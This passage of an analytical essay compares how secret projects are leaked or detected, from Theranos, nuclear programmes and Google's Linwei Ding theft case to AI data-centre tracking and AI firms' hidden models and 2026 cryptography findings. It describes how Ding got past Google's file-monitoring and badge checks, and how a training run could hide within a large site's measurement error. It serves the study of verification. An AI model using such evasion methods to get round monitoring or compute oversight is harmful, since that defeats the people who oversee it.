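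Financial incentives probably protected Renaissance's secrets more than its small size did. Its employees invest in its Medallion fund, so leaking the fund's methods would cut their own returns. The firm also sells no product that a rival could take apart. But Renaissance, like Bletchley Park, is a famous success, and funds whose methods leaked early may have closed unnoticed.

Theranos tried harder to hide information from its own staff. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and its president, Ramesh Balwani, kept teams from discussing their work with each other. The company stayed largely out of public view for about ten years before it began testing patients in Walgreens pharmacies in 2013. Its own device handled only about a dozen of the more than 200 tests the company offered, and staff ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines.

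Tyler Shultz, a young Theranos employee whose grandfather sat on the board, complained to New York State regulators in 2014. Another employee, Erika Cheung, later wrote to federal regulators. Former staff, including a laboratory director, also talked to John Carreyrou of *The Wall Street Journal*, who published the story in October 2015. The company's lawyers had tried to frighten several of them into silence. In 2022, a jury convicted the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

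Theranos hid a failure that could harm patients, so the case is better evidence of how employees react to wrongdoing than of how breakthroughs leak. Shultz and Cheung would have had much less reason to go to regulators about a device that worked. Employees who believed a hidden AI system endangered the public might report it to regulators, as Cheung did, especially if whistleblower laws protected them. If they saw it as a triumph and owned shares in the company, they might be as discreet as Renaissance's researchers.

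### What a startup in stealth has to disclose

A startup "in stealth" hides what it is building from the public, but it still has to tell some people in order to grow. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't tell what information is worth without seeing it, but no longer need to pay for it once they have seen it. Investors have the same difficulty with a startup's secret method. Most venture capital firms also refuse to sign confidentiality agreements before a first meeting, because they hear so many similar ideas.

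The Wire China reports that in April 2023, while Ding was at a Beijing startup, he and its chairman were trying to raise between 5 and 8 million dollars for a system to manage AI chips. The investment firm Sinovation Ventures turned them down, saying that the pitch left out too many technical points and that the firm needed more detail to judge whether the plan would work. Such feedback puts pressure on a founder who wants the money to disclose part of the method as well as its existence.

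A startup also has to tell recruits something about its project, because good engineers rarely leave secure jobs without knowing what they will work on. Suppliers need specifications. If a ten-person startup pitches to two people at each of 30 investment firms, 60 outsiders will have heard of the project before the startup hires anyone else. That is four times the 15 insiders who knew about the breakthrough at the hypothetical 5,000-person company.

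A large company can often avoid these conversations because it can fund the project from its profits, move staff from other teams and use machines it already owns. Some startups can limit them too. Theranos raised much of its money from wealthy people who had little experience of medical testing and did not insist on seeing how its device worked. But investors who don't ask how a technology works are also easier to deceive.

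### Linwei Ding and Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software for its AI data centers, which link thousands of chips to train large models. In May 2022, the same month he first spoke to the Beijing startup's chairman, he began copying confidential documents. He pasted them into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those to a personal account. Pasting the text removed labels that Google's monitoring software would have used to flag the files. He eventually copied more than 14,000 pages, according to The Wire China.

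Google's software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day. According to the US Department of Justice, its system was also designed to raise an alert when an employee's badge and laptop were in different places. Ding gave his badge to an intern, who swiped it at the office while Ding was in China, and Google missed the mismatch. In early December 2023, Google noticed that he had uploaded 66 files. An investigator closed the case after Ding told him he had no plans to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted everything.

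Ding was caught because he went looking for investors. On November 24, 2023, while still employed by Google, he presented his own startup, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, at an event in Beijing. The startup had two full-time employees and one part-time employee. He claimed on a slide that fewer than ten people in the world could build such large computing systems and that he was one of them. In late December, about five weeks after the talk, someone outside Google told the company about it. Google locked his laptop, searched its records and found uploads going back 19 months.

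Google's size made Ding harder to notice. In a company of 40 people, colleagues would probably have realized that he was in Beijing, whatever his badge records showed. But a company that small might not have kept such detailed logs, and without them it might never have learned what he took. If small companies discover fewer of their thefts, they will seem better at keeping secrets than they are.

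It is also unclear how much Google lost. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the stolen files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. They did say that he showed his investors a video that demonstrated Google's technology as his own. A defense expert found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild the system from the 105 documents at issue. But Ding had worked on the system, so he had some of the unwritten skill that another thief would lack. When the chairman asked in 2022 whether he could talk about Google's internal library, Ding replied that its documents were confidential but his knowledge would not be once he left.

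In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. The judge upheld the theft convictions but described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

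On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). By comparison, another engineer, Chenguang Gong, received 46 months after transferring more than 3,600 files from a California company that developed missile-detection technology for the government, according to the US Department of Justice. Ding is appealing his conviction. In October, the US government imposed sanctions on his startup and on MiraclePlus, the Chinese investment firm that backed it (Voice of America, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026).

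## What reveals a project when nobody talks?

Most trade secrets that reached court got out through an employee or business partner. Outsiders can also find a secret project on their own, by noticing what it builds, buys or emits, or what its scientists have stopped publishing. Intelligence agencies have looked for nuclear weapons programs this way since the 1940s, and researchers now use similar methods to find AI data centers.

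### Missing papers

Georgy Flerov guessed that the American bomb project existed by reading scientific journals. In 1940 he and a colleague had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without an outside trigger. By 1942 he was training as an engineer for bombers, but he still wanted to follow fission research. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on the subject for two years. He concluded that both sides in the war were working on a bomb.

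Flerov wrote first to Kurchatov, the future head of the Soviet project, and enclosed calculations and a sketch of a bomb. Kurchatov didn't answer, so in April Flerov wrote to Stalin. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

Moscow already had better evidence. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian explains that a spy's copy of the MAUD Committee's report reached Moscow in October 1941 and that officials did nothing with it. Stalin did not order a study of whether a uranium bomb was possible until September 1942, after further reports about German research. According to the New York Review of Books, it is doubtful that anyone can tell whether Flerov's letter alone would have made a difference.

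The missing papers suggested that secret projects existed but not how far they had progressed. According to the Linda Hall Library, German physicists had gone as quiet as American ones. Yet Holloway puts the entire German project at about 1,000 people, and it never came close to a bomb.

A gap in the journals can also have an innocent cause. Soviet nuclear research stopped in 1941 because most of the physicists had moved to other war work. An American who noticed a gap in Soviet journals and reasoned as Flerov did would have inferred a bomb project that did not yet exist. Such a gap is even weaker evidence for AI companies, which have ordinary commercial reasons not to publish.

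### What intelligence agencies saw

Until Hiroshima, the Soviet project was mainly laboratory work by perhaps 1,000 people. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000, Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, including about 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe and more than 200,000 doing construction work. *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a 2005 National Academies review, reports that the United States learned of the program soon after the war and had identified its main plants by 1948. The Americans seem to have missed the laboratory stage, when there was little to see.

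The review found that in every known case, US intelligence learned of a foreign nuclear weapons program well before the country had a weapon. The intelligence agencies were less good at judging how quickly the programs were advancing.

| Program | What the United States knew in advance | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | The main production plants, by 1948 | How soon the first test would come |
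| China | The Lanzhou uranium plant, two years before the first test | How much the plant could produce, and how soon |
| India | The facilities behind its first device | Preparations for the 1974 test |
| Iraq | Signs of a growing program in the 1980s | How extensive the program was |

Satellites supplied much of this evidence. In 1986, they recorded steam rising from a North Korean reactor's cooling tower, which showed that the reactor was running.

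In 1977 a Soviet satellite found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert, and the Soviet Union told the United States. South Africa had not yet built a bomb. Despite the discovery, it went on to build six, which President F. W. de Klerk acknowledged only in 1993, after the country had dismantled them. Outsiders therefore had strong evidence of the program 16 years before the government confirmed it.

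South Africa's secret weapons program reportedly employed about 1,000 people in all and never more than 300 at a time, although thousands more worked openly on mining and processing uranium. Bletchley Park had far more staff, but even if Germany had had satellites, they would have shown only a country house and some huts. The South African program was smaller but easier to detect because it needed a test site in the desert.

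### What inspectors missed

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have a worse record than the intelligence agencies. They check that countries without nuclear weapons are keeping their promise, made in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not to build any. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons after joining the treaty. Inspectors failed to notice secret work in six of them: Iran, Iraq, Libya, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia. In the seventh, North Korea, they discovered that the government had processed more plutonium than it admitted.

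The original inspection agreements covered nuclear material at sites that governments had declared. Negotiators assumed that national intelligence agencies would find any secret plants and report them, and many governments would not have accepted inspectors who could go anywhere. Iraq worked secretly in buildings next to the declared ones. Inspectors learned how close it had come to a bomb only after a US-led coalition defeated it in 1991.

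The National Academies count Iraq's nuclear program among those that US intelligence detected early, while Baker calls it the inspectors' most important failure. These judgments are compatible because the program was a shallow secret, meaning that outsiders had suspected for years that Iraq wanted a bomb but did not know about much of what it had built.

After 1991 the IAEA negotiated stronger agreements that let inspectors visit suspicious places almost anywhere in a country and test them for nuclear material. Baker found no known major failures under these agreements. But the agreements have faced few tests, because Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapon while one was in force. Inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three suspected sites there. But inspectors often cannot reach a firm conclusion. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries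 with the stronger agreements had undeclared nuclear activity.

Inspectors also rely, still, on intelligence agencies to tell them where to look. Baker compares this to testing many people's blood samples together, then retesting the individuals in any batch that looks suspicious. Satellite images and trade records can cover a whole country but produce false alarms. An inspection is far more reliable but too expensive to carry out at every large building.

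Detection works best when the forbidden activity produces a signal that travels far. A global network of about 300 stations monitors sound and ground waves from nuclear explosions and samples the air for the particles they release. It detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that governments have usually improved their detection methods after a crisis. The detection failure in Iraq led to stronger inspection agreements, and the discovery of a Pakistani scientist's smuggling network led to better tracking of trade and shipping. Allison and Herzog worry that AI will steadily make weapons programs easier to hide, so that detection falls behind between crises.

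### Did outsiders find every program?

The National Academies name 16 countries whose nuclear weapons programs the United States noticed early, and no country whose program it missed. Even if the 16 were a fair sample, a perfect record in so few cases would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 17 per cent.

But selection bias affects this sample too, since the list would omit any program that was quietly abandoned and never noticed. The list is also incomplete. It leaves out Yugoslavia, for example, which Baker includes. It also credits the United States with uncovering some programs that others helped to expose, such as South Africa's.

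Baker gives two reasons to think that few successful nuclear weapons programs remain hidden. Governments usually want rivals to know about their weapons, since a secret weapon can't deter them. Of the ten countries that have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to say so. New leaders also sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. Neither reason applies well to a failed program, and the first applies poorly to a company that would rather use a breakthrough quietly than deter rivals with it.

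### How much can disappear in the accounts

A government that already has nuclear material might leave some of it out of a declaration. Inspectors can check for omissions by comparing the declaration with their own estimate, but their estimate has a margin of error.

The National Academies give an example of a country that has 100 tons of material. Inspectors can estimate this to within 2 tons, with 95 per cent confidence, and they raise an alarm if the declared amount falls below their range. If the country declares 99.6 tons, they will raise an alarm only if they overestimate the true stock by more than 1.6 tons, so the missing 0.4 tons has about a 94 per cent chance of going unnoticed. If the country leaves out 2 tons, that chance falls to about 50 per cent.

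The margin of error is a percentage of a country's stock, so it covers more material when the stock is larger. The National Academies judged in 2005 that accounting alone might miss enough material for several hundred weapons in Russia or the United States, one or two dozen in Britain, France or China, and at most one or two in India, Pakistan or Israel. Even owners can't account exactly for their own stocks: by its own records, the US government produced or acquired 2.8 tons more plutonium than it can account for, a difference of 2.5 per cent.

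These estimates ignore spies, defectors and falsified records that inspectors might spot, so the true chance of detection is higher. They also cover only material that already exists. Production of new material is much easier to detect, though how much easier depends on the method. A reactor that makes enough plutonium for about ten bombs a year gives off some 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, and infrared sensors on satellites can detect it. But a modern plant that enriches enough uranium for the same number of bombs uses about 300 kilowatts of electricity, similar to a large commercial building.

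The National Academies estimated that either kind of program would need at least several hundred people, any of whom might talk. They concluded that a complete secret program would very likely be detected early, but that a country that already had hidden material could assemble weapons from it with much less risk of detection.

### Chips, power and cooling

Training a large AI model also requires specialized chips, electricity to run them, cooling equipment and a building to hold everything. How much the developer needs depends mostly on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model) and on how quickly it wants to finish.

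Suppose a model takes 10^26 operations to train. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a developer might get 40 per cent of that in practice. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s in January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts. At that ratio, the 32,000 chips would use a little over 20 megawatts.

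This calculation doesn't include the number of employees. Headcount affects the footprint only indirectly, because companies with more staff usually have more money to spend on machines.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a public database of the largest AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI's researchers find sites through news reports, satellite images and their own earlier work. They then use the images, permits and company statements to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost.

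Cooling equipment is one of the best clues. AI chips produce so much heat that a lot of the cooling equipment has to sit outside the buildings or on their roofs, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's researchers count the cooling units and fans and measure their size to estimate how much power a site can use. TechSpot notes that uncertainty about how fast the fans spin can change such an estimate up to twofold.

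Analysts also disagree about the same sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI ranks Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. Outsiders can't easily check which ranking is right because, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and does not publish it.

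Observers have plenty of time to notice a large data center, because construction takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Permits can reveal a project before there is anything to photograph. Power contracts and spending forecasts provide a rough check on the total being built. BloombergNEF's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* reports that the largest data center operators signed about half of all corporate clean power contracts in 2025. Between August 2025 and February 2026, analysts also raised their forecasts of 14 large developers' spending in the 2027 financial year by 56 per cent.

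These figures show that an industry is growing, but a power contract often doesn't identify the building that will use the electricity. The local utility's meter readings would show how much a site uses and when, and would be more accurate than counting fans. Utilities generally keep these readings confidential, so a regulator could get better evidence than the public has.

### The chips nobody has located

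Researchers can check for hidden projects much as nuclear inspectors do. They can use sales records to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers have sold, add up the chips at known data centers and see how many are unaccounted for.

Coverage has improved quickly. The database began with 13 American sites and about 15 per cent of the computing power that chipmakers had delivered, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That leaves 56 per cent uncovered, whereas nuclear accountants worry about errors of 2 to 4 per cent. If the same share applied to the January total of 15 million H100 equivalents, the database would miss more than 8 million, enough for about 260 of the hypothetical training runs at once.

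Most of the missing chips probably aren't secret. Many are likely in smaller or older data centers that nobody has had much reason to study. The largest sites are the easiest to find, and Epoch AI says in *Largest AI Data Center* that it is confident its data include most of the record-breaking ones from 2024 to 2028.

The gaps are larger in some countries than in others. Only three of the 86 sites are Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of public evidence. China has around 11 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses Epoch AI's data on who owns chips. Three large sites could hold a large share of that, so we can't work out how much is missing by comparing the two numbers. But an American company's new data center is more likely to attract public attention than a Chinese company's. Governments with their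 own satellites and spies may know much more.

Ownership is easier to track than location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI acknowledges that its ownership data are incomplete. The data also list chips by owner rather than user, so if a startup rents 32,000 chips from Microsoft, they are counted as Microsoft's.

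### What the building doesn't show

Epoch AI notes that companies may use a data center to run experiments, train models or run them for customers. All three need chips, power and cooling, so a satellite image of a busy site doesn't show which one is happening, let alone whether the model is an ordinary chatbot or something far more capable.

Nuclear inspectors can wipe a cloth over a wall and tell from the particles whether somebody has enriched uranium in the building. An AI training run leaves no such particles, so Baker suggests chips that log their own activity in a form the owner can't secretly alter. Inspectors would need the owner's cooperation to read the logs, though.

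The biggest companies therefore have the most visible buildings, but they can add a secret project with the least visible change. The 20-megawatt training run would use about 2 per cent of a one-gigawatt site's capacity, far less than the uncertainty in an estimate of the site's power use based on its cooling fans. A startup that built a new 20-megawatt data center for the same run would at least have to find land, apply for permits and buy chips. If it rented space at the larger site instead, satellite images would show no difference, and only the site's owner would notice the run.

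Nuclear monitoring has a similar blind spot. Allison and Herzog explain that the final work of turning material into a weapon can take place in small laboratories, so monitors concentrate on how countries get the material. That approach works because nobody can make a nuclear bomb without the material. Watching data centers will work equally well only if dangerous AI systems continue to need very large amounts of computing power. But better methods keep reducing the amount needed for a given result. Baker notes that the ideas and data behind AI progress are harder to track than the chips.

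Working out a dangerous idea may take few resources. In 1941 the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published openly and calculated that an atomic bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, much like Frisch and Peierls's result of the year before. They needed no factory for this, and even satellite images of their institute would have shown nothing unusual. Germany invaded before they could publish, and the work stopped.

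## What have AI companies kept secret, and for how long?

AI companies have repeatedly kept new models to themselves for months, even though anyone could photograph their data centers. Many of those models later became products, so some of the dates are public. The best-documented cases are from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

OpenAI and Anthropic both grew very quickly, which allows a rough comparison between small and large organizations. OpenAI had about 375 employees in January 2023 and about 770 that November. By March 2026 it had about 4,500, and the *Financial Times* reported that it planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. Anthropic grew from probably fewer than 100 people in 2022 to about 2,500 in early 2026. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has around 190,000 employees, most of whom don't work on AI models. These are total headcounts, and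 it is unknown how many people at each company knew about any particular model.

### GPT-4 and the first Claude

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the safety report it published with the model, and released it on March 14, 2023. When ChatGPT impressed the public in November 2022, it ran on an older model, and OpenAI had already had a much better one for three months.

People expected OpenAI to build a successor to GPT-3, so the secret was that GPT-4 was finished and how good it was. More than 50 outside experts knew, because OpenAI let them test the model for dangers. Bill Gates later wrote that in September 2022 he watched it answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly on a biology exam for advanced high school students. In February 2023 Microsoft put GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing, and described it only as a new model more powerful than ChatGPT's. People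 used it there for five weeks without knowing it was GPT-4.

Anthropic, a much smaller company, kept a similar secret. In March 2023, it disclosed in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic therefore had a capable chatbot about half a year before ChatGPT came out. Outsiders began to describe Claude in January 2023, and the company launched it on the same day as GPT-4.

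This was not much of a secret, because Anthropic's researchers had published a long paper about assistants very similar to Claude in April 2022. Specialists could read it, but the wider public didn't notice because few people were yet paying attention to a company of that size.

### Q*

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later, Reuters and The Information reported that the company had a project called Q*. Reuters wrote that several researchers had sent the board a letter about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity, and that the new system could solve grade-school math problems. The Verge cited a person who said the board never received such a letter. Altman, who was soon reinstated, called the report an "unfortunate leak", which more or less confirmed that the project existed.

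Ten months later, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first product of its reasoning research. The model works through a problem at length before it answers. Nobody outside the company knows exactly when the researchers made their breakthrough, so the leak shows when the breakthrough's existence stopped being secret but not how long it had been kept secret.

The leak revealed very little about the method. Many outsiders guessed from the name that OpenAI had combined Q-learning, a way of training software by trial and error, with a search algorithm called A*. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to stop competitors from copying it.

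In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had roughly 200 employees, published a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 and described how it had trained it. This was four months after o1-preview and 14 months after the Q* reports. Mark Chen, who helped lead research at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek may have had some help. DeepSeek also knew from o1 that the approach worked, much as governments knew after Hiroshima that a bomb was feasible.

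### Mythos and the mathematics model

In March 2026, *Fortune* reported that Anthropic was testing a model called Claude Mythos. The company had left a draft announcement and nearly 3,000 other unpublished files in publicly searchable website storage, which it blamed on human error. The draft described Mythos as the most capable model Anthropic had built and warned that it could be dangerous if hackers used it.

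Anthropic later disclosed that its staff had begun to use an early version on February 24, so the model's existence stayed secret for about a month. The company announced the model on April 7, so the *Fortune* report ended the secret only 12 days early. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. The leak happened because someone chose the wrong setting, not because an employee was disloyal.

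Five days after the *Fortune* report, Anthropic made another mistake and published about half a million lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Competitors could see how the tool worked, but the code did not include the underlying model or show how Anthropic had trained it.

OpenAI revealed its mathematics model deliberately. On October 6, 2026, it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It is unclear how long the model had been able to do this before the manuscripts were posted.

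In August, Dupré (2026) had reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that OpenAI was slowing the development and release of new models because of concerns about security and about whether the models would behave as intended. The report hinted that the company was holding something back, but outsiders could not tell whether those models included the one that wrote the manuscripts.

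The manuscripts gave cryptographers a more specific reason to worry, because encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly. Within days, The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that some of the field's best-known experts were concerned about what further advances might reveal. Like Flerov in 1942, they were inferring a probable secret from public evidence. By then, AI companies had apparently been discussing the same danger with the US government for weeks or months.

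### The cryptography discoveries

Most encrypted connections on the internet still depend at some point on RSA or elliptic curves. Breaking elliptic-curve cryptography means retracing a long series of steps between points on a curve, a different problem from the factoring that protects RSA. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so governments want to replace them with post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics.

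In 2026, researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some widely used internet encryption. Both companies told the US government. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an article for Axios, VandeHei (2026) dates their private conversations with the government to the summer and writes that "the secret held for months". Google was also involved, to a lesser extent. According to VandeHei, the companies had not cracked encryption, but they told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they plausibly could with enough computing power.

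Rumors began circulating online in the second half of November. The first major press report, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*, followed on November 30. It reported that Mark Chen, by then OpenAI's chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solution might break cryptography. According to *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026), Chen warned in the internal message that such a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and told staff to keep any such work need-to-know. OpenAI declined to comment.

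This leak came from an attempt to compartmentalize. To keep researchers away from a subject, Chen had to tell them which subject it was, and some of them presumably hadn't known it was sensitive. General Groves had a similar worry in 1943, when he hesitated to let censors send every American editor a list of atomic words to avoid. But Chen warned about what a breakthrough could do without revealing that anybody had made one, so the message gave away only part of the existence secret.

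The government confirmed the rest two days later, on December 2, when the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In a press release partly reprinted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency attributed the warning to AI companies' disclosure of new findings that affect how secure some of today's encryption is. Two other agencies joined the NSA in saying that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". That night, after private briefings, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in supporting the call, according to *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (Political Wire, 2026).

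On December 3, the *Financial Times* reported that unpublished breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warning, and the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Faisal (2026) reports in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency had made the request weeks earlier, before the online rumors began.

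On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they were the source of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were mathematical and had always existed. They promised to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

By then, many more people knew of the discovery, including some of the staff at two AI companies, the NSA, other American agencies and several technology firms. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. As with Frisch and Peierls's memorandum, the secret was useful for defense only if the people who knew it told others.

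### The lattice papers were a different discovery

Anthropic also published four papers on lattice cryptography on November 30, the day of The Information's report. Lattices are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. The main post-quantum standards depend on lattice problems that seem hard even for quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found a new quantum attack on some of these problems, along with results that support the security of others. The attack is theoretical and does not break the standards.

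The published attack and the secret discoveries concern different encryption. The lattice papers are about the mathematics behind the replacement systems, while the secret weaknesses are in systems already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI stated that these weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards.

The secret discovery was easy to confuse with Anthropic's lattice research, because the NSA issued its warning two days after Anthropic published the papers and didn't explain which discoveries it meant. On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's chief technology officer, told journalists that the secret discovery was new and valid, and that it was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

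### What outsiders still don't know

Anthropic and OpenAI have not published their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries, and nobody has officially named the affected algorithms. Whitehouse declined to name them or to say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

Within hours, outsiders began to narrow down what had been discovered. On the day of the NSA's warning, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He thought RSA and a larger curve might be safe for a while. He also suspected that the attack would run on ordinary computers, because a better quantum algorithm would be much less of a threat without great progress in building quantum computers, and the government had mentioned none.

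Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised more broadly that people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. This doesn't necessarily contradict Valsorda. Prince may have known that RSA was vulnerable too, or he may have preferred a warning too broad to reveal anything specific. By December 5 the rumors were specific enough that the consultant John D. Cook (2026) asked, in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, how strong 256-bit elliptic curves would be if the rumors were true.

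If Valsorda is right, a rival with a strong mathematical model would now know from the warning which of the many systems to study first, as well as that a weakness exists. Shamir's 1989 demonstration gave other cryptographers a similar clue. The government presumably accepted this risk because organizations can't replace their encryption in secret. Hours after the warning, the owners of four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive for nearly 17 years moved their coins to more secure addresses, knowing only that a weakness existed.

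### Did the companies stop?

Reports differ on whether all the companies paused after the NSA asked them to. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters article in the Jerusalem Post dated December 7, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research. Google had nearly stopped its work in November, and one source said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. A day earlier, VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

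In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and added safeguards to stop those models from helping to develop new attacks. They announced no pause. They also defended testing models' code-breaking abilities before release, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

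These accounts don't strictly conflict, because the companies did not deny a pause. They may have stopped looking for new attacks while continuing to test what their models could do. Altman said on a podcast the next day that the government was right to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when", which suggests OpenAI was following the NSA's lead. But the most specific evidence for a pause at Google and Anthropic comes from anonymous sources, and neither company responded to Reuters's request for comment.

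Three companies of very different sizes also kept their pauses secret at about the same time, and the order in which the pauses became public doesn't follow company size. OpenAI's came out first, because one internal message reached a reporter. Anthropic's stayed out of the press for one to two months. Google's lasted up to five weeks and came out last, although Google has by far the largest headcount.

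### Facts came out sooner than methods

Existence secrets that can be dated lasted between one month and about nine. Method secrets generally lasted longer.

| System | Approximate headcount | Existence secret lasted | How it came out | Method secret lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude | Anthropic, under 100 | About 9 months | Outside testers, then release | Anthropic published similar methods in April 2022 |
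| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 375 | 7 months | Release | 11 months, until an unofficial account |
| Q*, later o1 | OpenAI, 770 | Unknown | Press leak | At least 14 months, until DeepSeek's paper |
| Mythos | Anthropic, 2,500 | 1 month | Draft left in public storage | No known full disclosure |
| Mathematics model | OpenAI, more than 4,500 | Unknown | OpenAI's announcement | No known full disclosure |
| Cryptography discoveries | Anthropic and OpenAI, several thousand each | Roughly 3 to 6 months | Rumors, a leaked message and an official warning | Still secret in December 2026 |

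OpenAI refused to disclose GPT-4's size, design or training data when it released the model. The research firm SemiAnalysis published a detailed account in July 2023, four months after the release. OpenAI never confirmed it, so the 11 months in the table may be too short.

Even an accurate description of GPT-4 would not have let a rival build it at once. Competitors also needed chips, data and engineers with the right experience. Anthropic did not release a model that was clearly as good until about March 2024, when OpenAI had had GPT-4 for 19 months. The public learned what GPT-4 could do when OpenAI released it, but the company kept its lead over its rivals for another year.

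The methods behind GPT-4 and o1 each became at least partly public about four months after release. By comparison, rivals in Mansfield's 1985 survey took about a year to learn how a new product worked. AI researchers change employers often and discuss ideas freely, and the products provide clues. Models used only inside a company give outsiders less to study, so their methods may stay secret longer.

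Rediscovery seems to be getting faster too. Others took 16 years to rediscover IBM's differential cryptanalysis and four to rediscover GCHQ's RSA method. Anthropic and OpenAI apparently found their weaknesses within months of each other. They haven't revealed whether they found the same ones. If they did, neither had much of a lead, even though neither had published anything. In that case, a rival would need only a model of similar ability and a reason to try it on cryptography to find them too.

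### What the record suggests about size

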